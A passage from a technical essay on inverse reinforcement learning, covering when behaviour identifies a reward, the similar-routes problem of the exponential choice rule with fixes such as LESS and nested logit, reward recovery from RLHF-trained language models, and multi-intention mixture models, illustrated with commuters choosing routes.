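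Kim and colleagues work out when behaviour identifies a reward function, for trajectories of a fixed length with known transitions and no chance events. Under the exponential rule, behaviour determines each trajectory's total reward up to a shared constant, which they call weak identifiability. It may not show at which steps the agent earned that reward. Strong identifiability requires the possible trajectories to be varied enough for the observer to solve for the reward of each state and action, as in a system of linear equations. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and give simpler conditions. For instance, when transitions are deterministic, an agent who can stay at her starting point and reach every state within d steps reveals her reward in d + 1 steps.

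Chance can hide a motive completely. Kim and colleagues give an example in which the next state is random whatever the agent does. If every tram went to a random stop, a courier who loved the centre couldn't get there more often, and however long we watched her, she would choose between red and blue exactly as if she didn't care.

### Narrowing the set by assumption

When the environment doesn't change, researchers have to assume something about the reward, commonly that it depends only on the state. For the courier, this leaves only the reward for liking the centre. The data can sometimes refute the assumption. If she took the red tram 80% of the time from the suburb but 60% from the centre, no state-only reward would fit, because each tram goes to the same place from either stop. Her actual policy is consistent with the assumption, but the other two rewards fit it just as well.

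Even a reward that depends only on the state may not be unique. Cao and colleagues give a condition that applies when transitions are certain or the actions are varied enough. Two states are linked if some single state can lead to either of them in one step. The reward is identifiable, up to a constant, only if chains of these links connect all the states. Someone who spends every night at one of several homes and every day at one of several workplaces fails this condition, because she chooses among homes and among workplaces but never between a day and a night. An observer could add c to the reward for every night and subtract c/γ from the reward for every day without changing what she does.

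Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a neural-network method that Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2018, depends on this kind of assumption. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's moves from an imitator's, and derives a reward from the classifier. Kang shows that when the imitation is perfect, the classifier's score equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is the ν = 0 reward again. To resolve the ambiguity and recover the expert's actual reward, the method needs a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic transitions, a well-connected set of states and training that has fully converged.

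Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state instead. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacement, whose cost the researcher supplies from outside the model. Magnac and Thesmar proved that this is enough to determine all the other rewards. Kang calls it a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which choices the model can represent. That is fair for describing current behaviour, but the courier example shows that it can make forecasts wrong. If the observer sets the blue tram's reward to zero at both stops, the red tram's inferred reward is 1.39 at both. These rewards equal the logarithm of her policy plus a constant, so the forecast after the swap is 80% red. If she actually likes the centre, the true figure is 20%. Fixing the reward with a known engine price is much better than setting it to zero for convenience.

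Another way to choose among the rewards that explain a policy is to prefer simple ones. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, consider rewards that may change at every step, which makes the ambiguity worse because ν can then change at every step too. One of their methods provably finds a reward with the fewest switches. It works backwards from the end and starts a new reward only when the current one can no longer explain the policy. Their other method looks for rewards built from as few features as possible, without being told the features in advance. Both are sensible ways to choose, but the behaviour is equally consistent with an agent whose reward changes more often, so the answer depends on the assumption that her motives are simple.

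Other recent work makes these limits more precise but doesn't remove them. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one reward from the set by least squares and proves how accurately it can be recovered from a finite sample. *Fast Rates* shows that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories, though this error ignores differences that behaviour can't reveal. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads to nearly the same responses as the player's own. Even finding such an approximate reward can be impossible when the observer sees only one fixed pair of policies.

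### Recovery tests on language models

Researchers can know the true reward a language model was trained on, unlike a real driver's, so they can check what inverse reinforcement learning infers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer first trains a reward model to score responses as people would, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly while staying close to its earlier version. A researcher who has trained both models can set the reward model aside, apply inverse reinforcement learning to the language model's responses, and compare the inferred reward with the reward model.

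In theory, the reward is easier to infer here than in the courier example. If a whole response counts as a single action, no next state follows and the term γE[ν(s′)] disappears. Only one unknown constant per prompt remains, so the model's choices should reveal how the reward ranks any two responses to the same prompt.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tested this with five known reward models and Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. They assumed that training multiplies the probability of each response by the exponential of its scaled reward. They then trained a neural network to tell one response by the trained model from four by its earlier version, and used the network's scores as the recovered reward. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. (The paper's introduction gives at least 0.89 in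 every case, but in its results 0.89 is the highest of the five.) The two rewards agreed on which of two responses was better 84 to 88% of the time. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, and the gains beyond that were small.

Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' responses to the original model's in 46 to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the recovered reward is functionally equivalent to the true one. But in a separate comparison, a method that copies the behaviour without learning a separate reward reached 49.6%, compared with 48.1% for their method. A good copy of the behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the reward. The rank correlations are a better measure, and they show that the method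 recovers much of the training reward but not all of it.

An earlier test gives less reason for confidence. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then looked for a reward that separates the trained model's responses from the earlier model's by as wide a margin as possible, which is an older approach than maximum entropy. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% and 89% accuracy. These figures measure agreement with toxicity labels, though, not closeness to the reward used in training. In fact, both recovered rewards slightly beat the true one at this task, so they can't have been the same function. The fitting procedure also had help, because the researchers paired non-toxic responses from the trained model with toxic ones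 from the earlier model. In a simpler experiment with single adjectives, where they did compare rankings, the rank correlation was only 0.40. (They used Kendall's measure, which tends to give lower values than the one in the *IR³* tests.)

In the same study, the fitting procedure produced 60 reward models for the smaller language model, one after each round of training. Eight of them classified toxicity about equally well but scored sentences differently, some mainly by penalising toxic ones and others mainly by rewarding harmless ones. All eight came from one language model trained on one reward, so the differences came from the fitting and not from people, although Joselowitz and colleagues see them as a strength because they could reflect the variety of human preferences. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) treats the ambiguity more cautiously, using a Bayesian method that keeps a probability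 distribution over the possible rewards, so that someone checking a language model can see how much uncertainty about its reward remains after observing its behaviour.

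## How the maximum-entropy model treats similar trajectories

The courier's rides did not determine her reward, even though she made all of them. Ten people made the 100 trips to the town centre, and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits one reward to all the trips, regardless of who made them. It also counts every route as a separate alternative, even when two are nearly identical.

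### What the fit keeps from the data

The fitting procedure maximises the average log-likelihood per trip, θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). When the reward is a weighted sum of features and each turn leads to a known place, the trips enter this expression only through f̃, their average feature counts. An observer who wrote down "100 trips, 24.5 minutes, 0.6 toll gates" and then burned the records would still fit the same weights. (If the trips had different origins and destinations, each pair would have its own Z, and the observer would also need the number of trips for each pair.)

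Random transitions complicate this. In the older formula, as Snoswell and colleagues write it, the factor for chance events doesn't contain θ, so the fit still depends only on the averages, but this is the formula that lets drivers choose whether the ferry is in. Under causal entropy, leaving out discounting and terms without θ, the log-likelihood of one trip is

$$\theta\cdot f(\tau)-V(s_0)+\sum_t\Big(E[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t]-V(s_{t+1})\Big)$$

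The last sum measures the driver's luck, the difference between what she could expect after each action and what she got. Luck averages out over unlimited data, so Gleave and Toyer can drop the sum in that case. They warn that it may not be zero in a finite sample, though ignoring it is reasonable when the dataset is large.

In a small dataset, matching the raw average time can make the inferred weight depend heavily on chance. Suppose 28 drivers choose between the sure road, which takes 20 minutes, and the ferry road, and one of them takes the ferry road. Their choices imply a time weight of −2.20, whether or not the ferry was in. Now suppose the observer matches the raw average time instead. If the ferry was out, the trips averaged 21.4 minutes and the weight is −1.50. If it was in, they averaged 19.6 minutes, which is lower than the expected time under any policy, so no finite weight fits.

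When chance is involved, the correct likelihood therefore requires the number of times drivers took each turn at each junction, not just average feature counts. These numbers are still totals over all the drivers, so they don't record which driver took which turn.

### Settled drivers and varying drivers

Suppose each of the ten drivers made ten of the 100 trips. Here are two ways of dividing the trips among them:

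| | Trips on A | Trips on B | Trips on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Settled drivers** | | | |
| Each of six drivers | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of three drivers | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| One driver | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| **Varying drivers** | | | |
| Each of ten drivers | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The average feature counts are the same in both cases, so the method fits the same weights. The log-likelihood is −89.8 in both, so the quality of the fit doesn't distinguish them either.

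The difference is obvious once the trips are grouped by driver name. If all trips were independent draws from the fitted model, two trips by the same driver would use the same route 46% of the time. The actual figure is 40% for the varying drivers and 100% for the settled drivers. The chance that ten drivers following the fitted model would each stick to one route for ten trips is less than one in 10²².

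The weights also mean different things in the two cases. A toll that counts as 6.8 minutes could describe all the varying drivers, with some variation from day to day, but it may describe none of the settled ones. If each settled driver takes the best road for her, and only time and tolls count, then the six on A put the toll at less than ten minutes and the three on B put it at more than ten. No value of the toll explains the choice of the driver on C. The randomness in the fitted model then represents differences between drivers who are each perfectly predictable.

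If the council closes route C, one settled driver loses her usual route on every trip, while each varying driver loses it on one trip in ten. The fitted model puts the chance of taking A at 60% even for a driver who has just taken B ten times in a row.

Knowing who made each trip would show whether the variation is between drivers or within each driver's trips, but it wouldn't explain the variation, since the six drivers who always take A could have six different reasons for doing so.

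Ziebart and colleagues pooled data from 25 taxi drivers, described the resulting weights as a "collective utility function", and suggested that a system could personalise its recommendations by watching a single user. Fitting a separate reward function to each person works badly for drivers who always take the same route. For a driver who always takes A, larger weights always fit better, so the weights grow without limit. The driver on C gets a positive weight on time, as if she enjoyed long drives. Mixture models, which sort drivers or trips among a few reward functions, are a compromise between one reward function for everyone and one for each person.

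### Copies of an option

Even if all ten drivers shared one reward, the exponential rule would model similar routes poorly. Under the rule, the ratio of the probabilities of A and B is exp(θ·f(A) − θ·f(B)), which doesn't depend on any other route. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Adding a new route therefore lowers the probabilities of A and B by the same proportion.

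The classic objection comes from the economists Gerard Debreu (1960) and Daniel McFadden (1974). In the version given in *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021), a traveller is indifferent between her car and a blue bus and takes each half the time. Then a red bus starts running, identical except for its colour, which she doesn't care about. You would expect her to keep driving half the time and to split the other half between the buses. But the rule has to keep the car and the blue bus equally likely, and the two buses are equally likely too, so each option gets a third and her predicted car use falls from 50% to 33%.

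*The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) reverses the example. The traveller uses the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time, and the model fits her choices easily. When the blue bus stops running, the model predicts that she will drive on two trips out of three, although she would presumably take the red bus instead of the blue one. The model's fit to her original choices would not have revealed this problem.

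The same thing happens on the way to the town centre if the council splits route B around a park, so that drivers can pass on either side in the same 30 minutes. With the old weights, the model now divides trips between A, the two sides of the park and C in the ratio 6 to 3 to 3 to 1. Route A drops from 60 trips in 100 to 46. By the model's accounting, the average driver is also 1.2 minutes better off, solely because drivers can choose a side of the park.

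In the economists' reading, the model's mistake is to draw a separate private amount for each side of the park, as though a driver's hidden reasons for passing on the left were unrelated to those for passing on the right. But if the nursery is further along B, she passes it whichever side she takes, so it gives her the same reason to choose either.

Those forecasts hold the reward fixed. If the observer refits the model after the split, the error appears in the reward instead. Suppose the drivers' preferences stay the same and they behave sensibly, with 60 trips on A, 15 on each side of the park and 10 on C. Their average feature counts haven't changed, but the set of possible routes has, and so Z has too. The fitted weights become −0.81 for time and +0.58 for the toll. These weights reproduce the trips exactly, but they imply that drivers would go seven minutes out of their way to pay a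 toll.

Ziebart and colleagues considered it an advantage that their model gives equal probability to routes with equal reward. In their example, three paths with the same reward connect two places, and two of the paths begin with the same turn. Their model assigns each path a probability of one third. A method that works turn by turn assigns one half to the path with its own first turn and one quarter to each of the others, and it splits the probability differently for the return journey. On the taxi data, the average log-probability of a recorded trip was −6.85 under their model and −7.91 under the turn-by-turn method, so a typical trip was nearly three times as probable under their model.

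Counting routes separately is sometimes reasonable, depending on what the two paths share. If they differ only in which side of a block they pass, they are near-duplicates, like the red bus and the blue bus, and the turn-by-turn split looks right. If they part after the first hundred metres and cross different neighbourhoods, giving each of the three routes a third of the probability is more sensible. The turn-by-turn method can't tell these cases apart either, since it groups paths by where they fork rather than by how similar they are.

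### The case for the exponential rule

Some people want independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, uses it to derive the exponential rule from a short list of axioms, and the central step is easy to follow. Suppose the ratio of the probabilities of any two actions depends only on the difference between their Q values, through some function ψ, and better actions are more likely. The ratio of a to b, multiplied by the ratio of b to c, has to equal the ratio of a to c. Therefore

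$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)=\psi(d_1+d_2)$$

and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials. The argument needs at least three actions. With two, many other rules would do.

Deriving the soft Bellman equation from there requires a further axiom that an action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared. Pitis calls this a strong assumption and says that much of the derivation depends on it.

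The axioms describe how an artificial agent should choose. An engineer may well want them, because she can then add or remove actions without changing the relative probabilities of the others. They are not evidence about how drivers choose, and Pitis does not present them that way. Pitis considers independence compelling when the actions are separate, and offers a test that could also be used when observing people, which is to check whether the ratio of two options' probabilities changes when other options are added or removed.

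Pitis also gives a case where the rule goes wrong. A language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The rule gives the ten paraphrases about 91% of the probability in total and the one different response about 9%. *RLHF and IIA* (2023), which studies the same problem in training language models on human feedback, uses "dog", "cat" and "feline" as three guesses at someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" start with half the probability each, adding "feline" reduces "dog" to a third.

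### Testing the rule on people

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) gave people a version of the bus problem in a browser. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle, and the instructions asked them to choose a short path from a start to a goal that avoided the obstacle. One group could choose a path to the left of the obstacle, a mirror-image path to the right, or a path through it, which was included to catch people who hadn't read the instructions. The other group saw the same three paths plus two more on the right, with the same length and number of turns as the first two.

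The researchers recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed the attention check. In the first group, 47.5% went left. If the right-hand paths are equally attractive, the exponential rule, which Bobu and colleagues call the Boltzmann model, predicts that the two extra paths will reduce that share to 23%. But 41% of the second group went left.

Their own model, LESS (short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), predicts no reduction at all, so it gives 47.5%. It divides each trajectory's exponential by the density of similar trajectories around it:

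$$p(\tau)\propto\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\int s(\tau,\tau')\,d\tau'},\qquad s(\tau,\tau')=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f(\tau)-f(\tau')\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity s is largest when two trajectories have the same features and decreases as their features diverge, at a rate controlled by σ. Three nearly identical paths each get about a third of the weight they would have alone. In the study, the left path had a density of one and each right path had a density of three.

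The observed 41% is closer to the LESS prediction than to the Boltzmann one. A chi-square test rejected the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the second group had only 37 people, 15 of whom went left. The test also treats the 47.5% as exact, though it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for chance in both groups raises the p-value against the Boltzmann prediction to about 0.08. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the others, which neither model predicted. I read the result as a sign that people partly group similar paths, as the bus example suggests.

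The correction changes inferred rewards as well as predictions. When a demonstration has many similar trajectories around it, the Boltzmann model counts them all as good alternatives that the person passed over, so it infers too little from her choice. It infers too much from a demonstration in a sparse region. In the park example, LESS halves the weight of each side of the park (provided σ is small enough to keep B and C apart), and refitting returns the original −2.20 and −1.50.

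Bobu and colleagues checked this in simulations where they knew the true reward. They drew 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, and each model recovered the reward better from its own demonstrations. So LESS helps only to the extent that people choose as it assumes.

Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The true rewards were unknown, so they measured consistency, meaning how little the inferred reward changed when they compared a demonstration with different random samples of alternative trajectories. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS was more consistent than the maximum-entropy model with samples of up to 100 trajectories, but the two did not differ significantly with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, LESS was less consistent. They leave open whether it was also less accurate.

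### Nested logit

Economists have an older repair. McFadden's nested logit, from 1978, sorts the options into groups, or nests, and splits the choice in two. The traveller picks between car and bus, and then between red and blue. In Pitis's notation, with nests N₁, N₂ and so on,

$$P(a\mid N_k)=\frac{e^{\beta_k Q_a}}{\sum_{b\in N_k}e^{\beta_k Q_b}},\qquad P(N_k)\propto\Big(\sum_{b\in N_k}e^{\beta_k Q_b}\Big)^{\mu/\beta_k}$$

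Here β_k controls how sharply the traveller distinguishes between options inside a nest, and μ controls how sharply she distinguishes between nests. The ratio μ/β_k determines how much an extra copy of an option counts. A nest of n equally good options carries the same weight as n^(μ/β_k) separate options. When the ratio is 1, two buses count as two options and the model reduces to the ordinary exponential rule. When it is near 0, they count as about one option, and the traveller still drives about half the time.

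The two predictions in the grid study are the ends of this scale. A ratio of 0.26 makes the three right-hand paths count as 1.33 paths and gives the observed 41% exactly, though one adjustable number can always match one observed share. The economists interpret a low ratio to mean that the hidden reasons for choosing one option in a nest mostly apply to the others too.

Nested logit requires the researcher to group the options into nests in advance. This is easy with buses but harder with roads, where a trip can share its first half with one route and its second half with another. LESS allows degrees of similarity, but someone has to choose the features that measure it. These can include ones that don't affect the reward, such as which side of the obstacle a path takes.

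### Similar options and similar motives

Both repairs describe resemblance among the routes that drivers could have taken. They don't explain why the routes drivers did take resemble each other. With 60 trips on A, 15 on each side of the park and 10 on C, nested logit would put the ratio for the two sides near zero. Settled drivers would produce those figures if the three who always take B divided their trips between the two sides and nobody else changed routes. Varying drivers would produce them if each still took B three times in ten, for reasons that apply on both sides of the park. The low ratio is correct in both cases, and it means only that a driver who can't pass on the left will pass on the right.

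Neither repair recovers which driver made each trip, so both would fit the settled and the varying drivers identically. The density in LESS doesn't depend on θ, so when the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the fit still depends on the trips only through their average feature counts. Standard nested logit uses only the number of trips on each route, totaled over all drivers.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object more broadly to models of noisy choice, because people depart from the best option in systematic ways and act for reasons that a utility function doesn't contain. In the grid study, 22 of the 37 people who saw the extra paths went right. Some may have liked that side, and others may have taken the first short path they noticed. LESS groups the three right-hand paths because their features are similar, whatever led people to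 choose them.

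## Models in which different trajectories have different hidden intentions

The settled drivers and the varying drivers produced identical totals, so telling them apart required knowing which driver made each trip. A mixture model can use this information by assuming that each driver has one of a few *intentions*, each with its own reward function. The intention is a latent variable, which means that nobody observes it but the model uses it to explain the trips. The observer must infer the reward functions and the drivers' intentions at the same time.

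Let ρ_k be the share of drivers who have intention k, and θ_k the weights in its reward. The probability of driver i's whole record of trips, D_i, is

$$P(D_i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\prod_{\tau\in D_i}\frac{e^{\theta_k\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta_k)}$$

The product covers all her trips because she keeps the same intention throughout. Most papers attach an intention to a single trajectory instead, so the product has only one term. (Other models let the intention change partway through a trajectory.)

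### Sorting drivers and refitting rewards

The observer knows neither the drivers' intentions nor their rewards. If she knew the intentions, she could fit one reward to each group in the usual way, and if she knew the rewards, she could work out which one best explains each driver. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) addressed this problem with expectation-maximisation, a technique for fitting models when part of the data is missing. The observer starts with a guess at the rewards and the share of drivers with each intention, then alternates between two steps.

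In the expectation step, she calculates how probable it is that driver i has intention k, given the current guess. This number is the intention's *responsibility* for the driver:

$$u_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\,P(D_i\mid\theta_k)}{\sum_{j}\rho_j\,P(D_i\mid\theta_j)}$$

In the maximisation step, she sets each ρ_k to the average of its responsibilities and refits each reward to all the trips, weighting driver i's trips by u_ik. The gradient for the maximum-entropy model is still observed feature counts minus expected ones, but the observed counts are now a weighted average. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, and she stops when the estimates stop changing.

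Suppose she tries two intentions on the settled drivers. She guesses that half the drivers have each intention, that the first leads to shares of 70%, 20% and 10% on routes A, B and C, and that the second leads to 50%, 40% and 10%. Ten trips on A are 1.4¹⁰, or about 29, times as probable under the first intention as under the second, so the first has 97% of the responsibility for a driver who always uses A. Ten trips on B are about 1,000 times as probable under the second. Ten trips on C are equally probable under both, so each intention has 50% of the responsibility for the driver on C.

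After refitting, 92% of trips under the first intention go to A and 8% to C. Under the second, 5% go to A, 81% to B and 14% to C. In the next round, the second intention has 99% of the responsibility for the driver on C, because the small difference between 8% and 14% compounds over ten trips. The procedure soon settles on two groups, the six drivers on A and the four others.

The table gives the best log-likelihood for different numbers of intentions. In the last column, the observer doesn't know which driver made each trip and has to treat each trip as a separate draw.

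| Intentions | Settled drivers | Varying drivers | Settled drivers, names lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −89.8 | −89.8 | −89.8 |
| 2 | −29.2 | −89.8 | −89.8 |
| 3 | −9.0 | −89.8 | −89.8 |
| 4 | −9.0 | −89.8 | −89.8 |

With three intentions, the only uncertainty left in the settled drivers' trips is which driver belongs to which group. Extra intentions don't improve the fit for the varying drivers, because a 60–30–10 split already describes each one's ten trips as well as possible. The last column is constant because a mixture of distributions over three routes is itself a distribution over those routes, and a single reward already matches the shares exactly. So the mixture model can find hidden groups here only if each driver contributes several choices and the observer knows which choices belong together. One long trajectory can be as informative as ten short ones if it contains enough decisions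 that depend on the intention.

We can infer little about why each group behaves as it does, even from the fit of −9.0. The routes of the drivers on A and B still show only whether their toll weights are above or below ten minutes, and the driver on C still appears to enjoy long drives. If she is going to a nursery, the model has correctly put her in a separate group but inferred the wrong motive for it.

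### Puddles and a simulated highway

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tested their method in a 5 × 5 grid with puddles in the middle. One simulated expert always avoided the puddles on its way to the goal, and another ignored them. The researchers gave the algorithm 12 unlabelled paths, five from the first expert and seven from the second, and allowed it five intentions. It found two distinct policies and three copies of them. Asking for too many intentions therefore did no harm, but a person had to look through the five policies and recognise the two experts.

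The next experiment used a simulated three-lane highway. A human subject drove in four styles, such as avoiding collisions but not minding going off-road, or hitting every car while staying on the road. The algorithm, now allowed six intentions, had to learn what a driver wanted from a new recording in one of these styles. It calculated how likely each intention was given the new recording, averaged the intentions' rewards weighted by those probabilities, and planned with the average. This worked much better than pooling all the earlier recordings as if they came from one driver, and better than learning from the new recording alone. The comparison shows that grouping recordings by intention helps when driving styles differ, but four assigned styles acted out by one person are easier to separate than the styles found in real traffic.

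They also tried seven inverse reinforcement learning methods in the maximisation step. The two that maximise likelihood did best. These were maximum entropy and their own method, in which the agent randomises at each action.

### Choosing the number of intentions

The simplest approach is to fix K in advance. A researcher who doesn't know K can fit several values and apply a penalty for complexity, such as the Bayesian information criterion. Going from one intention to three adds six parameters to the toll model, which carries a penalty of about 14 points of log-likelihood if the 100 trips are treated as the sample. The log-likelihood rises by 81 points for the settled drivers, so a researcher using this criterion would choose three intentions for them, but only one for the varying drivers.

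Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, let the data determine K. They used a Dirichlet process, a prior distribution that places no upper limit on the number of groups. In the version that researchers call the Chinese restaurant process, the observer takes out one of M drivers at a time and reassigns her. Before looking at her trips, the observer gives these probabilities to her joining group k, which has M_k other members, or starting a new one:

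$$P(\text{group }k)=\frac{M_k}{M-1+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{new group})=\frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}$$

Suppose the driver on C comes last, after six drivers have formed a group on A and three on B, and α is 1. Her prior probabilities are 0.6 for joining the A group, 0.3 for joining the B group and 0.1 for starting a new one. If neither existing intention sends more than 5% of trips to C, the probability of ten such trips in a row is at most about one in ten trillion under either. A new group is therefore far more probable, once the algorithm tries a reward that favours C. As Arora and Doshi describe it, the method repeats this until the groups and rewards stabilise.

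The prior on the number of groups matters more when the data favor one grouping less strongly. For ten drivers, the prior mean is 2.9 groups if α is 1 and 5.8 if α is 5. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) combines the same prior with maximum-entropy models and neural-network rewards. In tests with three true intentions, raising α increased the number the method recovered, and values between 0.5 and 1 gave the best imitation. Imitation was worse in versions that fixed K at two, which was too few, or five, which was too many. The wrong number of intentions did more harm here than in the puddle world, possibly because the tasks were harder and each demonstration was only eight steps long. Because the inferred count depends partly on α, it isn't a direct measurement of how many motives people have.

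*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes earlier work by Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf that gives every trajectory its own reward and links the rewards only through a shared prior. Such a prior can keep the weights from growing without limit for a driver who always takes A, but it doesn't reveal groups. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divided the observations into smaller sets so that a much simpler reward could explain each set. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, alternated between grouping and fitting rewards, without fully solving for every group's reward in each round, and tested this on simulated driving.

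These methods are still in use. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) recovered two reward types perfectly in a 10 × 10 grid, as measured by the adjusted Rand index. This index compares two groupings pair by pair and equals 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Their single-reward baseline scored 0, which is the only score possible for a model that puts everyone in one group.

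### Hidden codes in adversarial methods

Mixture models need the probability of each trajectory under each reward, which takes a lot of computation when a robot has many joints and moves continuously. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) avoids this calculation. Like adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, it trains an imitator to fool a classifier. Li, Song and Ermon (2017) note in *InfoGAIL* that GAIL produces a policy without directly estimating a reward.

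InfoGAIL adds a hidden code to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Before each trajectory, the imitator receives a random code, for instance a number from one to K, where K is fixed in advance. Training encourages the imitator to behave so that another network can predict the code from the trajectory, and different codes come to produce different styles of behaviour. Ess-InfoGAIL, a 2023 extension by Huiqiao Fu and colleagues, also uses a small number of labelled demonstrations to tie the codes to known styles.

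A code has to distinguish trajectories, but it doesn't have to represent a motive. In the grid study with the obstacle, a model could easily learn one code for passing on the left and another for passing on the right, even if everyone wanted only to reach the goal.

### Starting from a better guess

Expectation-maximisation can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists, so the initial guess matters. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, proposed a warm start that first clusters trajectories by their feature counts. It then sets each cluster's initial share according to its size and fits an initial reward to each cluster. Expectation-maximisation then starts from these shares and rewards.

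In the simplest version, a cluster's average feature counts serve as its first reward weights. The researchers proved that this works well if the intentions are far enough apart. Roughly, the typical trajectories τ and τ_a of one intention must satisfy

$$f(\tau)\cdot\big(f(\tau_a)-f(\tau_b)\big)\ge d>0$$

for every trajectory τ_b that doesn't belong to that intention. The weights copied from the cluster then give its own trajectories a higher reward than outsiders. The proof tolerates some atypical trajectories and some mistakes in the clustering.

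The toll routes show how this condition can fail. The researchers advise subtracting the average trip from each route's feature counts, which gives (0.55, −0.6) for route B and (1.05, −0.6) for route C. With B's own values as weights, B earns 0.66 and C earns 0.94, so the initial reward for drivers who always take B implies that they prefer C. This happens even though the two routes are easy to tell apart, because C lies further out in the same direction. Fitting the initial reward by maximum likelihood, the researchers' other version, would avoid this problem.

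Another limitation of the theorem is that it only bounds how much the responsibilities would change in the next round of expectation-maximisation. A small change means that the algorithm has nearly converged, but possibly to the wrong rewards.

Snoswell and colleagues tested the warm start in a simulated world where an agent crosses lanes of terrain such as water, dirt or grass. Each of three intentions favoured a different terrain, and the researchers drew 100 demonstrations on each of 100 random maps. The algorithm needed an average of 17.2 rounds when it started from random guesses and 3.4 when it started from a maximum-likelihood warm start. The final fits were almost equal, with an average negative log-likelihood of 20.05 from random guesses and 19.65 from the warm start. But the value lost by acting on the learned rewards was 6.75 from random guesses and 3.70 from the warm start. An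 algorithm that knew every trajectory's true intention lost 3.65. Two solutions can therefore explain the behaviour about equally well even though one gets the rewards much more wrong, and an observer of real drivers could not calculate the value lost.

They also applied the method to taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments. A preliminary clustering suggested about three intentions. The groups overlapped enough to violate the separation condition substantially. The maximum-likelihood warm start still reduced the average number of rounds from 3.3 to 1.2, but starting from cluster averages did not reduce it.

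According to the fitted rewards, 85 to 90% of the taxi drivers preferred roads with higher speed limits. Other groups preferred the eastern suburbs or non-highway roads. The drivers' true intentions are unknown. The features included the distance driven in each part of the city, so some groups may reflect where passengers were going. The researchers mention that a passenger may ask for the cheapest or fastest route, in which case the intention behind the trip is partly the passenger's.

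### Grouping by reward or by motion

The warm start groups trajectories by their features and then uses the rewards to correct the groups. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) argue for leaving out the correction. They call the usual approach reward-first, because it groups trajectories by the reward that would have produced them. In their behaviour-first approach, an algorithm groups trajectories with similar movements and only then infers a reward for each group. They describe this as separating "what happened" from "why it happened".

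Mone and colleagues make three criticisms of reward-first methods. Many require the number of intentions in advance. When one procedure learns both groups and rewards, a mistake in one can cause mistakes in the other, and it is hard to tell where the problem started. Researchers also can't examine the groups without running the policies the method has learned. These criticisms apply best to adversarial methods such as Ess-InfoGAIL. Mone and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian methods already infer the number of intentions, but they think these methods require too much computation for continuous movement.

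Their own method, CoMI-IRL, begins by putting all the measurements of states and actions on a common scale. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, then converts each trajectory into a list of 32 numbers. The network trains without labels or rewards. It processes each trajectory twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, to produce two slightly different summaries z and z′. In simplified form, the main training loss for trajectory i is

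$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i')/T}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j')/T}}$$

where sim measures how closely two summaries point in the same direction, and T controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. Reducing the loss pulls a trajectory's two summaries together and pushes other trajectories away. Further terms do the same with short segments, so that a segment resembles the rest of its own trajectory.

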